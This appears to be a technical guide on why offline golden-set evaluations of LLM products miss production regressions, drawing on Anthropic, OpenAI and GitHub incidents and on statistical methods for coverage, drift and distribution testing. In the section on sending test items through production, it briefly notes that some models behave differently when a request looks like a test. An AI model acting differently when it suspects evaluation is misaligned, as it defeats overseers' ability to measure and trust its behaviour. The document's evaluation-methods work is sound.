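| Corrupted output | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | By September 2 |
| Wrong choice of likely tokens | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | From September 4 |

The first fault sent some Sonnet 4 requests, about 0.8% at first, to servers configured for an upcoming million-token context window. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of traffic among servers, unintentionally sent more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

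About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning the server that answered one request was likely to answer the follow-ups. Some users therefore got many bad replies while others noticed nothing, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

The second fault was a misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context, so a Thai greeting could appear in the middle of an English reply, or code could contain obvious syntax errors.

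The third fault dates back to December 2024, when Anthropic discovered that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero. The model computed probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler could convert some operations to 32 bits, so different steps of the calculation could rank different tokens as most probable. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. The code used a faster, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and its results could be badly wrong with some model setups and batch sizes. The bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic then switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

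Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and a canary release. It gives several reasons why these checks missed the faults or why finding them took so long. Its evaluations were noisy, and they missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that grades only the final result would pass a run where the model made a syntax error and then fixed it, even though the user had to wait. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and when complaints spiked on August 29, engineers didn't immediately connect them with the load-balancing change.

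### How a fault disappears in an average

If a fault affects a share $f$ of requests and lowers their pass rate by $L$, the overall pass rate falls by $fL$. Anthropic didn't publish the loss on misrouted requests, so suppose it was 30 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by $0.008\times30=0.24$ points, and at 16% it falls by 4.8 points.

| | 0.8% misrouted | 16% misrouted |
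|---|---|---|
| Fall in the average | 0.24 points | 4.8 points |
| Misrouted requests expected among 100 test items | 0.8 | 16 |
| Paired items needed for 80% power | about 107,000 | about 260 |

The last row uses the earlier formula for paired items and assumes that the test build and production give different outcomes on 10% of items. A fault one-twentieth as common needs about 400 times as many items, because the required number is inversely proportional to the square of the drop. These figures also assume that the items go through production. A gate that runs only on a test build with no misrouting can't detect this fault, no matter how many items it uses.

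The problem is much easier if the team knows which server answered each request. If 80% of replies from the right servers pass and only 50% from the wrong ones do, the team needs to grade only about 30 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the team would need fewer than 4,000 requests to get about 30 misrouted ones.

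Rare faults can still reach many people. If each request independently had a 0.8% chance of misrouting, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one bad reply. With sticky routing, fewer users encounter the fault, but each affected user gets more bad replies. The failure rate per request is the same either way, so a team should also report the share of users with several failures.

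### A caching bug that needed an idle hour

Some faults appear only under a particular condition, and a test that never creates that condition will miss them, however many items it has. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one from March 2026. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history, so the reasons for each edit are available to the model on later turns. The system also keeps recently processed text in a *prompt cache* to avoid processing it again, and removes that text after a period of inactivity.

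Returning to a long conversation can therefore use up much of a user's allowance. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme example of a user with 900,000 tokens of history who sends a message after an idle hour, when nothing is left in the cache, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes*. On March 26 Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session after more than an hour.

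The software cleared Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn was lost. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it was doing what it did, and users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Later requests also missed the cache, which Anthropic believes explains complaints about usage allowances running out too fast.

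The change passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and internal use. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers, and the other changed how the app displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and they fixed the bug on April 10. Two other changes that spring, a lower default for reasoning effort and a length limit in the system prompt, added to the complaints.

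Some users routinely resume sessions after an idle hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. The developer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open and estimated that he spent more time prompting in them than in recent ones. Willison is an unusually heavy user, but his example shows why a team should measure how often a condition occurs in production before deciding that it is too rare to test. Anthropic decided to have more of its staff use the exact public build so that they would encounter the same faults as customers.

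### Memory and user history

The system users get can also differ from the tested one when nothing is broken, because many products adapt to the user. Angelina Wang and colleagues recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each participant logged in to their own account, pasted 13 set prompts into new chats and copied the replies into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, two came from MMLU (a multiple-choice test of knowledge) and two from ETHICS (a test of basic moral judgement). The researchers also sent the prompts to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through an interface with no memory.

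One prompt asked for companies the user might like. Replies named Tesla 93% of the time and Patagonia 91% in the test without memory, but only 35% and 37% in users' accounts. This difference doesn't show a loss of quality, since a personalised product may be right to give more varied recommendations. But on one MMLU question, replies in users' accounts included all four answer options, only one of which was correct.

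Wang and colleagues estimated the effect on a whole benchmark by putting a stranger's chat history or an invented user profile before each of 514 MMLU questions, with ten simulated users per method. Scores varied more across simulated users than across repeated runs without memory. The variation across users was comparable to the 3.7-point gap between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the score for every simulated user was lower than every score from the runs without memory.

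The study used only thirteen prompts, and the researchers chose the four benchmark questions because the answers already varied without memory, so the results for those questions probably exaggerate the typical effect. About half of the people who started the survey didn't finish it. The chat products may also have had different system prompts and tools from the programming interface, so memory may not account for all of the difference. The simulated users avoid that problem, but a random stranger's history may distract a model more than a user's own would.

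Like other sources of error, personalisation matters most to a release gate when it affects the candidate model and the current one differently. A team can check this by running both on the golden set, first with no memory and then with a few realistic user profiles.

### Sending the test items through production

The team should send the golden items through the same path as a customer's request, using the public version of the app and an ordinary account. A gap between the test build's results and production's is meaningful only if it is larger than the gaps between repeated runs of the test build. It is safer to use items that resemble ordinary requests, since some models behave differently when a request looks like a test.

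The team should also spread test requests over many sessions and several days. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that requests can share routing states, which makes their results dependent. Suppose 16% of sessions go to a faulty server and stay there. If the team sends 64 items in one session, it has an 84% chance of missing the fault. If it sends each item in a separate session, that chance is about one in 70,000.

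OpenAI took a similar approach when it investigated complaints about Codex. Tibo reports that engineers ran evaluations on each type of hardware and on every version of the command-line app from 0.40 onwards. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI removed it. The team found several small causes for the complaints rather than a single large one. One was a sampling bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. After its 2025 incident, Anthropic also decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

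### Comparing distributions of replies

A pass rate ignores most of what a reply contains. A *two-sample test* instead asks whether two sets of replies could have come from the same distribution, and it needs no reference answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this approach to language model services using a measure called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Let $a$ and $a'$ be two replies to the same prompt from the test build, and $b$ and $b'$ two from production. With a similarity function $k$,

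$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}[k(a,a')]+\mathbb{E}[k(b,b')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

The MMD is high when replies from the same system resemble each other more than they resemble replies from the other system. Suppose the test build answers "yes" 90% of the time, production answers "yes" 60% of the time, and both otherwise answer "no". Let $k$ be 1 for matching answers and 0 for different ones. Two test-build replies match with probability 0.82, two production replies with 0.52, and one from each with 0.58, so the MMD is $0.82+0.52-2\times0.58=0.18$. For longer replies, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which both texts had the same token. A team can check whether a value is larger than chance would produce by repeatedly shuffling the replies between the two groups and recalculating it.

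With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed from those of the weights Meta had released. A detected difference isn't necessarily a loss of quality. On programming problems, the distance between two models' replies correlated only moderately with the difference in their accuracy ($R^2=0.39$).

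MMD is also poor at detecting faults that affect few requests. It is a squared distance, so if a share $f$ of replies come from a faulty server, it shrinks to $f^2$ of its full value. At 16% that leaves 2.6%, and at 0.8% only 0.006%. *API-TAIL* (2026) set thresholds to tolerate legitimate variation in temperature, system prompts and other settings, and found that adapted versions of this test and of another older method had zero power when a different model answered 10% of 200 requests.

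API-TAIL looks for individual odd replies instead. It measures how surprising each reply is under the expected model, adjusts the temperature to remove any shift shared by the whole batch, and counts the replies that remain very surprising. In the same comparison, its power was 0.33 for one pair of models and 0.89 for another. It requires access to the model's weights. The temperature adjustment can remove shifts that a release team would want to find, such as one caused by the wrong system prompt, so the team would also need to compare whole distributions.

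Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, asked models for random digits and strings, because models have characteristic biases when they try to be random. When another model answered 5% of requests, about 64 requests were typically enough to separate affected from unaffected services well, compared with about 32 at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Halving the share doubles the number of requests needed, whereas halving a change in an average quadruples the number needed to detect it. This works only if the wrong model sometimes gives replies that the right one would be very unlikely to give, and closely related models were much harder to tell apart.

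Thai characters in an English reply are a similarly clear sign, and Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters after its 2025 incident. If a share $f$ of replies are faulty, a share $t$ of those contain such a sign, and normal replies almost never do, the chance of seeing at least one sign in $n$ independent requests is $1-(1-ft)^n$. With $t=0.5$, a 95% chance takes about 750 requests when $f$ is 0.8% and 36 when $f$ is 16%. Misrouting between servers that run the same weights might leave no obvious sign, in which case the team still has to grade replies.

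Cheaper tests can check for later changes to a service. Some services return *log probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens. Chauvin and colleagues recorded these every hour for the first token after the prompt "x". Over more than four months, they flagged 37 suspected changes across 189 services, though no provider confirmed one. They suggest that providers add the test to their own monitoring. For services that return only text, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, used prompts for which two first tokens were almost equally likely, so that even a small change to the model would change which was more likely. They found lasting changes in 8 of 53 services over 23 days. One matched a public notice that the host had replaced the model. These tests suit changes that affect every request. With about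 15 requests a day, the second test would have only an 11% chance per day of encountering a fault that affected 0.8% of requests.

### Varying the session and recording what produced each reply

To find faults like the Claude Code caching bug, the team can run the same task on the test build and in production, and compare the results in a new session, a long one, a session resumed after two hours, and a long session resumed after two hours. Moving the app's clock forward is quicker than waiting, but it won't make the server's cache expire, so some runs need a real pause. Long sessions can lose quality in other ways too. When a conversation fills the context window, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary, and Tibo reports that performance fell as the number of summaries in a session grew.

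Each reply also needs a *fingerprint*, a record of every component that produced it. This includes the versions of the weights, serving software, chat template and app, along with the numerical precision, chip type, server group and sampling settings. It should also include active experiments, whether memory was on, session length, idle time, and a hash of the system prompt and tool descriptions. The hash, a short code computed from the text, lets the team check whether two prompts match without storing them in every log entry. If the gate records the same fields, comparing its fingerprints with those from production may show how the two systems differ before anyone runs another test.

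The team can also use fingerprints to look for components associated with bad replies. OpenAI changed Codex's feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that handled it. The engineers also modelled how hourly user retention varied with the app version, operating system, server cluster, hardware and other features. To reduce the number of possible causes, they removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and moved all internal use to the setup customers had.

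Comparing quality between servers can mislead, because servers don't receive random requests. Long-context servers normally get longer and probably harder requests, so their average quality may be lower even when nothing is wrong. The team should compare short requests on those servers with short requests elsewhere, or send the same requests to both. If it tests 40 harmless components at a 5% significance threshold, about two will falsely appear to affect quality, so it should retest any component that appears to on new requests.

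## Finding kinds of request the test set leaves out

If the golden items score about the same in production as in the test build, the served system probably isn't why the drop didn't show up offline. The golden set may lack the kinds of request on which the candidate got worse. Rerunning the same items won't reveal that, so the team has to compare the golden set with a random sample of production traffic.

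### How golden sets come to leave things out

Teams usually start a golden set with failures they already know about. Anthropic's guide to evaluating agents recommends beginning with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, drawn from the bug tracker, the support queue and the checks developers already run by hand. This works well for a new product, where most changes have large effects, but the set covers only what someone noticed and reported. Anthropic first evaluated Claude Code on narrow areas such as concision and file edits, and later added more complex behaviours such as over-engineering.

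Tests written after a complaint also tend to check for the failure users reported but not the opposite one. If users complain that an assistant doesn't search the web when it should, the team adds requests that need a search, and the next version may search for almost everything. Anthropic therefore tested web search in Claude.ai with both questions that need a search, such as ones about the weather, and questions that don't, such as who founded Apple.

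Golden sets also over-represent requests that are easy to grade. This bias can be strong in public benchmarks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) mapped tasks from 43 benchmarks for AI agents onto US occupations. Most effort went into computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although 88% of management work and 70% of legal work is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute this to convenience, because tasks with clear instructions and easily checked results are simpler to turn into tests. *AlphaEval* (2026) adds that benchmark designers choose tasks from finished work with well-specified requirements, while production tasks often have constraints that outsiders can't see.

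Only 17.1% of the 445 language model benchmarks reviewed in *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used random sampling for any of their items, while 39.3% relied at least partly on data that was easy to get. Such data can have a hidden bias. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a model's good score on it doesn't predict how the model will do with larger numbers.

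Before a product has users, the team has to imagine their requests. GitHub's *Finding leaked passwords with AI* describes a feature that uses an LLM to find passwords in code. Engineers curated the test cases by hand, and the first version did reasonably well on them. In a private preview, it failed badly in some customers' repositories because the model struggled with unusual file types and structures. GitHub then added cases from the preview customers' reports and had GPT-4 write more, using lessons from past alerts in open-source code. Reports from early customers fill gaps in the test set, but preview customers may use a product differently from later ones.

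### A missing slice, a wrong weight and an unscored behaviour

A coverage gap can be a *missing slice*, a kind of request that users send and the golden set lacks. A slice can also have the *wrong weight*, meaning its share of the golden set differs from its share of traffic. A third kind of gap is an *unscored behaviour*, a quality of the reply that no check grades, even though the golden set contains the right requests. For example, a support assistant might stop telling customers how long a refund takes, and a check that only looks for the refund in the database would still pass it. OpenAI's GPT-4o update had this third kind of gap, because no pre-release evaluation tested for sycophancy.

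Suppose a golden set contains slices A, B and C, and production also has a slice D:

| Slice | Share of golden set | Share of production | Candidate's change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | +4 points |
| B | 30% | 25% | +1 point |
| C | 10% | 20% | −2 points |
| D | 0% | 15% | −12 points |

The gate and production weight these changes differently:

$$\Delta_{gate}=0.60\times4+0.30\times1+0.10\times(-2)=+2.5$$

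$$\Delta_{prod}=0.40\times4+0.25\times1+0.20\times(-2)+0.15\times(-12)=-0.35$$

The candidate passes the gate and makes the product slightly worse. *Reweighting* tries to correct the gate by counting each slice according to its share of production. The team has no results for D, so it has to scale up the shares of the other three until they add to one:

$$\Delta_{known}=\frac{0.40\times4+0.25\times1+0.20\times(-2)}{0.85}=+1.7$$

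The reweighted gate still approves the candidate. Of the 2.85 points between the gate and production, wrong weights account for 0.79 and the missing slice for 2.06. If a share $u$ of traffic belongs to missing slices, then

$$\Delta_{prod}=(1-u)\,\Delta_{known}+u\,\Delta_{missing}$$

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a model's accuracy in the same way, into a part for situations with enough data and a part for the rest. Reweighting corrects only $\Delta_{known}$. If the team treats the result as an estimate for all traffic, it assumes that D also gained 1.7 points. In this example, the candidate is better overall as long as D loses less than 9.7 points, and the team can check this only with results from D. If the two versions' outcomes differ on 20% of D's items, the earlier sample-size formula gives about 80 items for an 80% chance of detecting a 12-point drop.

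Reweighting also makes the result noisier, because a few items from C now count for more. If scores vary equally within each slice, 100 reweighted items in this example give about as precise an estimate as 83 items sampled in the right proportions.

Real changes can move slices in opposite directions, as the fall in document-based answers in Commey's prompt experiment suggests. The experiment had three suites of 30 cases. One asked for data in JSON (a structured text format), one for answers from supplied documents with citations, and one for replies that followed format instructions. Two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered each case once under five prompts. Qwen passed these numbers of cases:

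| Prompt | Data extraction | Document answers | Instructions | Total of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 |
| Short instruction-following text added | 4 | 24 | 20 | 48 |
| Generic rules added to the user prompt | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 |
| Guidance that keeps each task's own rules | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 |

The generic rules lowered the total by only two cases, because a gain of 18 in extraction offset most of the losses elsewhere. The full system prompt raised the total by 15 but lost ten cases in document answers. A team whose users mostly ask about documents would choose the wrong prompt if it looked only at the total or had only the extraction suite.

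The size of these effects probably doesn't carry over to other products. Commey wrote the prompts, cases and checks, and made some of the cases from templates. Much of the extraction gain came from getting the models to stop wrapping their JSON in other text, which the strict check rejected. Llama 3 showed no loss on document answers under the generic rules, going from 19 to 22, a change small enough to be chance, but Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be explained that way.

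### Mapping golden items onto traffic

To look for missing slices, the team draws a random sample of production requests, perhaps 2,000. An *embedding model* turns each request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists, and a clustering algorithm groups requests whose lists are similar. The team then assigns each golden item to the nearest cluster, or to none if it is far from all of them, and records each cluster's share of traffic and number of golden items. A cluster with 3% of traffic and no golden items may be a missing slice. Golden items that match no cluster may represent requests that the team imagined or that users have stopped sending.

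Embeddings mostly capture topic, so the team should also compare languages, file types, request lengths and numbers of turns. Clustering GitHub's test cases by topic alone might not have revealed the unusual file types.

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, measured such a gap. They collected about 6,000 questions on climate change from three logs of people using LLMs, and compared them with about 3,000 questions from a benchmark that LLMs had generated from textbooks. An LLM proposed topics for each question. After repeatedly merging near-duplicates and editing the results by hand, they had a list of 25 topics. The LLM then labelled each question with up to three of these topics, the user's intent and the expected form of the answer.

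Atmospheric science's share of the benchmark was about 63 percentage points larger than its share of users' questions. The benchmark had almost nothing on climate policy or the energy transition, which users often asked about. Around 60% of its questions were requests for a fact, about 40 points more than among users' questions, which were more often requests for advice or help with writing. The differences in intent and answer form remained when Liu and colleagues looked only at atmospheric science. A team that corrected only the topic shares of such a test set would therefore still have the wrong kinds of question within each topic.

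The three logs had very similar topic shares, which makes it less likely that one unusual group of users produced the result. The comparison used only the first message of each conversation in the two general-purpose chat logs, so it can't show gaps in later turns.

A team without access to traffic can use a model's internal activity to look for gaps in a test set. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks this activity into many separate concepts, and checked which concepts ten benchmarks activated. None of the benchmarks activated 314 of the concepts, about 1%. An LLM then picked out concepts that a given benchmark lacked but would be expected to cover. AGI Eval, for instance, lacked one about assessing evidence thoroughly and objectively. This method can't show whether a product's users need a missing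 concept, so it can suggest tests but can't measure coverage.

### Training a classifier to tell golden items from traffic

The results of clustering depend on which features the team chose and how finely it divided the requests. The team can also check for differences without clusters, by training a classifier to distinguish golden items from production requests. It mixes equal numbers of each, trains the classifier on part of the mixture, and tests it on the rest. Accuracy near 50% means this classifier could not reliably distinguish the two.

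Let $p(x)$ be how common a request is in production and $q(x)$ how common it is in the golden set. The best possible classifier gives the request this probability of coming from production:

$$c(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

In the worked example, a classifier that could tell only which slice a request belonged to would give A a probability of 0.40 of coming from production, B 0.45, C 0.67 and D 1. It would guess "golden set" for A and B and "production" for C and D, and be right 62.5% of the time. That accuracy would make the difference look mild, even though the golden set has no requests from D, which makes up 15% of traffic. The team should therefore read the requests with the highest probabilities as well as checking the overall accuracy. Dividing each probability $c$ by $1-c$ gives $p/q$, the weight that reweighting would need. For D this is infinite because the golden set has no D requests,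 so reweighting can't fill the gap.

Pal and colleagues point out that tests for a shift between two datasets don't measure how much of the traffic has too few examples. Traffic can have the same distribution as the test data and still contain many rare kinds of request that a finite test set misses.

The classifier may also rely on differences unrelated to the kind of request. If engineers corrected the spelling in golden items and replaced customers' names with "Jane Doe", the classifier could reach 95% accuracy from those clues alone. The team can rewrite the golden items and production requests in a uniform style, then retrain the classifier to see what differences remain. The team should also test the model on some requests with their original spelling mistakes, because it may handle those worse.

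### Estimating the traffic in clusters nobody has seen

A random sample will miss some rare kinds of request too. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the *missing mass* as the total probability of everything that didn't appear in a sample. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953, estimates it from the number of clusters seen exactly once, $f_1$, and the sample size, $n$:

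$$\hat u_{unseen}=\frac{f_1}{n}$$

If 120 of 2,000 sampled requests are each alone in their cluster, the estimated share of production requests that fall outside the known clusters is 120/2,000, or 6%. A request removed from the sample would have no cluster-mate among the other 1,999 only if it was alone in its cluster, which is true of 120 of the 2,000. A new production request should fall outside the known clusters about as often.

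The Good-Turing figure of 6% estimates how much traffic would remain uncovered even if the team added a test for every cluster in its sample. To estimate how much traffic the golden set misses now, the team counts the sampled requests in clusters with no golden item, which would give about 15% in the worked example. Applying the Good-Turing formula to the golden set would be a mistake because the team didn't choose those items at random.

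*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) warns that the estimate is unbiased but has extremely high variance. If there are half as many clusters with two requests as with one, a 6% estimate has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points with 2,000 requests and 2.4 points with 200. These figures assume that requests are independent, so the team should take only one from each user. Otherwise, one customer with an unusual problem could fill a cluster with requests that no one else would make.

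The result also depends on how finely the team divides requests. Pal and colleagues studied data from motion sensors worn during activities such as walking. Sorting one dataset by activity gave 14 categories, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78. The finer categories left more of the data in groups with few examples. When they divided another motion dataset even more finely, about 95% of it fell into groups with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, and concluded that poor coverage is a general property of such systems. But any small dataset looks poorly covered if its categories are fine enough, so the 95% figure partly reflects the division they chose.

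A team should put requests in separate categories if the product might handle them differently, and use the same categories when comparing months. The clustering method must also allow clusters of one request. If it forces every request into one of 50 large groups, there will be almost no singletons, and the estimated missing mass will be near zero.

### Reading failures without preset categories

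These methods compare requests, not replies, so they can't find an unscored behaviour. To find one, someone has to read the candidate's replies. *AI Evals* recommends that a person who knows the users write free-form notes on at least 30 traces before looking at an LLM's suggestions, which could bias what they notice. It also advises against writing a detailed rubric first, because reviewers who are checking a list tend to overlook problems that aren't on it.

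The notes should describe anything that made the product less useful, even if the model wasn't at fault. For example, a reply might say that an order has shipped but leave out the tracking link because the assistant has no way to fetch one. The reader waits until the notes are written to group similar ones into categories and count them, and then keeps reading new traces until they no longer add or change categories.

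This stopping rule can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs in 2% of conversations has an 87% chance of appearing in 100 random traces, but a failure that occurs in 0.5% has only a 39% chance. Searching for long sessions, repeated attempts or negative feedback finds some rare failures faster. The guide recommends keeping some random traces in every batch, because targeted searches tend to find problems the team already knows how to recognise.

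For each category, the team checks whether the golden set contains similar requests. If it doesn't, the set needs new items. If it does but the existing checks pass the bad replies, the set needs a new check.

### Filling the gaps

Where privacy rules allow, the best new items are real requests from the missing slice. If there are too few, an LLM can write more, but *AI Evals* warns that simply asking for test queries gives generic and repetitive ones. It suggests first choosing features that vary between users, such as the type of problem, the customer's mood and any earlier contact. The team combines these by hand into about 20 cases, has an LLM suggest more combinations, and asks it to write a request for each. Synthetic requests can't show how common a failure is. They also tend to miss the quirks of specialised documents and are often unrealistic in languages for which LLMs have little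 training data.

GitHub used synthetic cases this way in 2026 to evaluate its filter for false alarms in secret scanning. Engineers grouped errors by whether they came from the model, prompt, input, pipeline, dataset or label. They then wrote cases for recurring patterns, such as placeholders, test code and missing context, and used these cases alongside realistic data.

GitHub's test inputs kept the code around each flagged value, including other strings that looked like credentials. This exposed a failure where the model plausibly explained the wrong string. A cleaner test set with one obvious candidate per example would have hidden it. GitHub also found that it couldn't take labels directly from production. Developers close alerts for many reasons, such as having replaced a leaked credential, so a closed alert isn't necessarily a false alarm.

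GitHub measured its 95% reduction in false alarms on this offline data. In June 2026, GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy* reported a 75.76% reduction on alerts that customers had confirmed as false, against a target of 65%. It gives the number of alerts as 1,500 in a figure but as "hundreds" in the text. GitHub doesn't explain why the two reductions differ, but they could come from different alerts or different versions of the filter.

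A test set made up only of false alarms is another one-sided test, because a filter that suppressed every alert would score 100% on it. Measuring how many real credentials the filter wrongly hides requires a test set that includes some. The June post says that detection stayed strong but gives no number, and GitHub was still evaluating the approach on live traffic.

### The length limit in Claude Code

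On April 16, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 together with a new instruction in Claude Code's system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write more than its predecessor, which helped on hard problems but used more tokens. The instruction was to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Anthropic said several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions in the evaluations it ran.

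While investigating complaints about Claude Code, engineers ran a broader set of evaluations and tested the prompt by *ablation*, removing lines to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20 and concluded that it had hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes.

Anthropic doesn't say what the evaluation tested, so the original set may have lacked a kind of task or a check for some behaviour, or had too few items to detect a drop of that size. A drop on one evaluation out of many could also be chance, though that is less likely because it appeared in both models. An instruction like this one would score well on a suite that tests for concision, so the suite also needs tasks where a short reply leaves out something the user needs.

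Ablation can miss the effect of lines that overlap. If two lines both tell the model to be brief, removing either one may change little, so a team should also try removing related lines together. Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues the line-by-line ablations. For changes that might make the model less capable, it is adding longer trial periods and gradual rollouts.

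### What wider coverage costs

With a fixed budget, more slices mean fewer items in each. Suppose the budget covers 600 items, and the two model versions have different outcomes on 20% of them. With three slices of 200 items, the gate has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 8 points in any one slice. With 20 slices of 30 items, the drop has to be about 18 points for the gate to have the same chance of detecting it.

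The number of items in a slice doesn't have to match its share of traffic. A team can test 80 items from slice D and still count it as 15% of the overall score. It can test fewer items from slices that the change is unlikely to affect. Pal and colleagues also propose weighting each category by how serious a failure would be, which would give a rare but dangerous kind of request more weight than its share of traffic.

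More slices also mean more false alarms. If the gate tests each slice separately at a 5% significance level, a harmless candidate has a 14% chance of failing at least one of three independent slices and a 64% chance of failing at least one of 20. Testing each of the 20 slices at a stricter 0.25% level lowers that 64% to about 5%, but each slice then needs about 2.2 times as many items to detect the same drop. The team could instead retest each failed slice on fresh items and block the release only if it fails again. That also lowers the chance of a false alarm across the 20 slices to about 5%, but if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, the gate would miss that drop 36% of the time.

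## Finding test items that are out of date

A team can approve a worse candidate even when its golden set covers every kind of request, because some of the items are out of date. Adding new slices doesn't help, since the outdated items still count towards the score. The team has to check whether each item still resembles what users ask, has the right reference answer and works with the current product.

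### Four ways items go out of date

| What changes | Example for a support assistant | Effect on the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of requests | Customers who used to ask short questions now paste in whole order histories | The score describes last year's traffic |
| The correct answer | The refund window shrinks from 60 days to 30 | Correct replies fail and outdated ones pass |
| The product or its tools | A new order-lookup tool replaces the one an item expects | Good versions fail for reasons unrelated to quality |
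| Difficulty relative to current models | Every recent version passes the item | The item no longer tells versions apart |

The first two changes have standard names in statistics. Let $X$ be a request and $Y$ its correct answer. *Covariate shift* is a change in $P(X)$, the mix of requests, while $P(Y\mid X)$, the correct answer to a given request, stays the same. *Concept drift* is a change in $P(Y\mid X)$ while $P(X)$ stays the same. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) gives these definitions, but the review *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) uses "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution of requests and answers. A monitoring tool that reports drift may therefore have detected only a change in requests.

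Adding new requests to the test set corrects for covariate shift, but concept drift requires new reference answers. A monitor that checks only requests can't detect a new refund policy, because customers may keep asking the same question in the same words.

### How a few outdated answers reverse a decision

Suppose a golden set has 100 items and a change in refund policy makes 8 of the reference answers wrong. The incumbent's prompt contains the new policy. The candidate's prompt is based on an older copy, so the candidate follows the old policy.

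| | Correct on the 92 valid items | Matches the old answer on the other 8 | Matches the current answer on the other 8 | Gate score | Score by current policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | 81 | 7 | 0 | 88% | 81% |
| Incumbent | 83 | 0 | 7 | 83% | 90% |

The candidate passes the gate with a five-point lead although it is nine points worse. If a share $a$ of reference answers is outdated, and on those items version $v$ gives the old answer with frequency $o_v$ and the current one with frequency $c_v$, the gate overstates its score by

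$$a\,(o_v-c_v)$$

That is +7 points for the candidate and −7 for the incumbent, so the comparison moves by 14. The most it can move is $2a$, here 16 points, which happens if one version always gives the old answer and the other always gives the current one. Correcting the outdated answers therefore cannot reverse a lead larger than twice their share.

Deleting the eight items would put the versions in the right order but hide most of the difference between them, because it would remove the refund questions on which the candidate does worst. The scores would become 88.0% and 90.2%. It is better to keep the items and correct their answers.

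Public benchmarks contain many outdated items. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge, using an LLM to pick out questions whose answers change over time and a search tool to look up the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the reference answers to these time-sensitive questions appeared outdated, depending on the benchmark. A benchmark's age alone was a poor guide, since the lowest and highest figures both came from benchmarks released in 2019. Some of the apparent ageing is lookup error, because human reviewers found only about 90% of the lookups accurate.

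Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the current answer but the benchmark marked it wrong. This happened on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions for GPT-4o mini, and on 9% to 15% for the older Llama 2 7B. Newer models don't always have higher rates. Llama 3.2 3B came out after GPT-4o mini, but its rates were only 9% to 11%, probably because a small model knows fewer current answers and so has fewer of them marked wrong.

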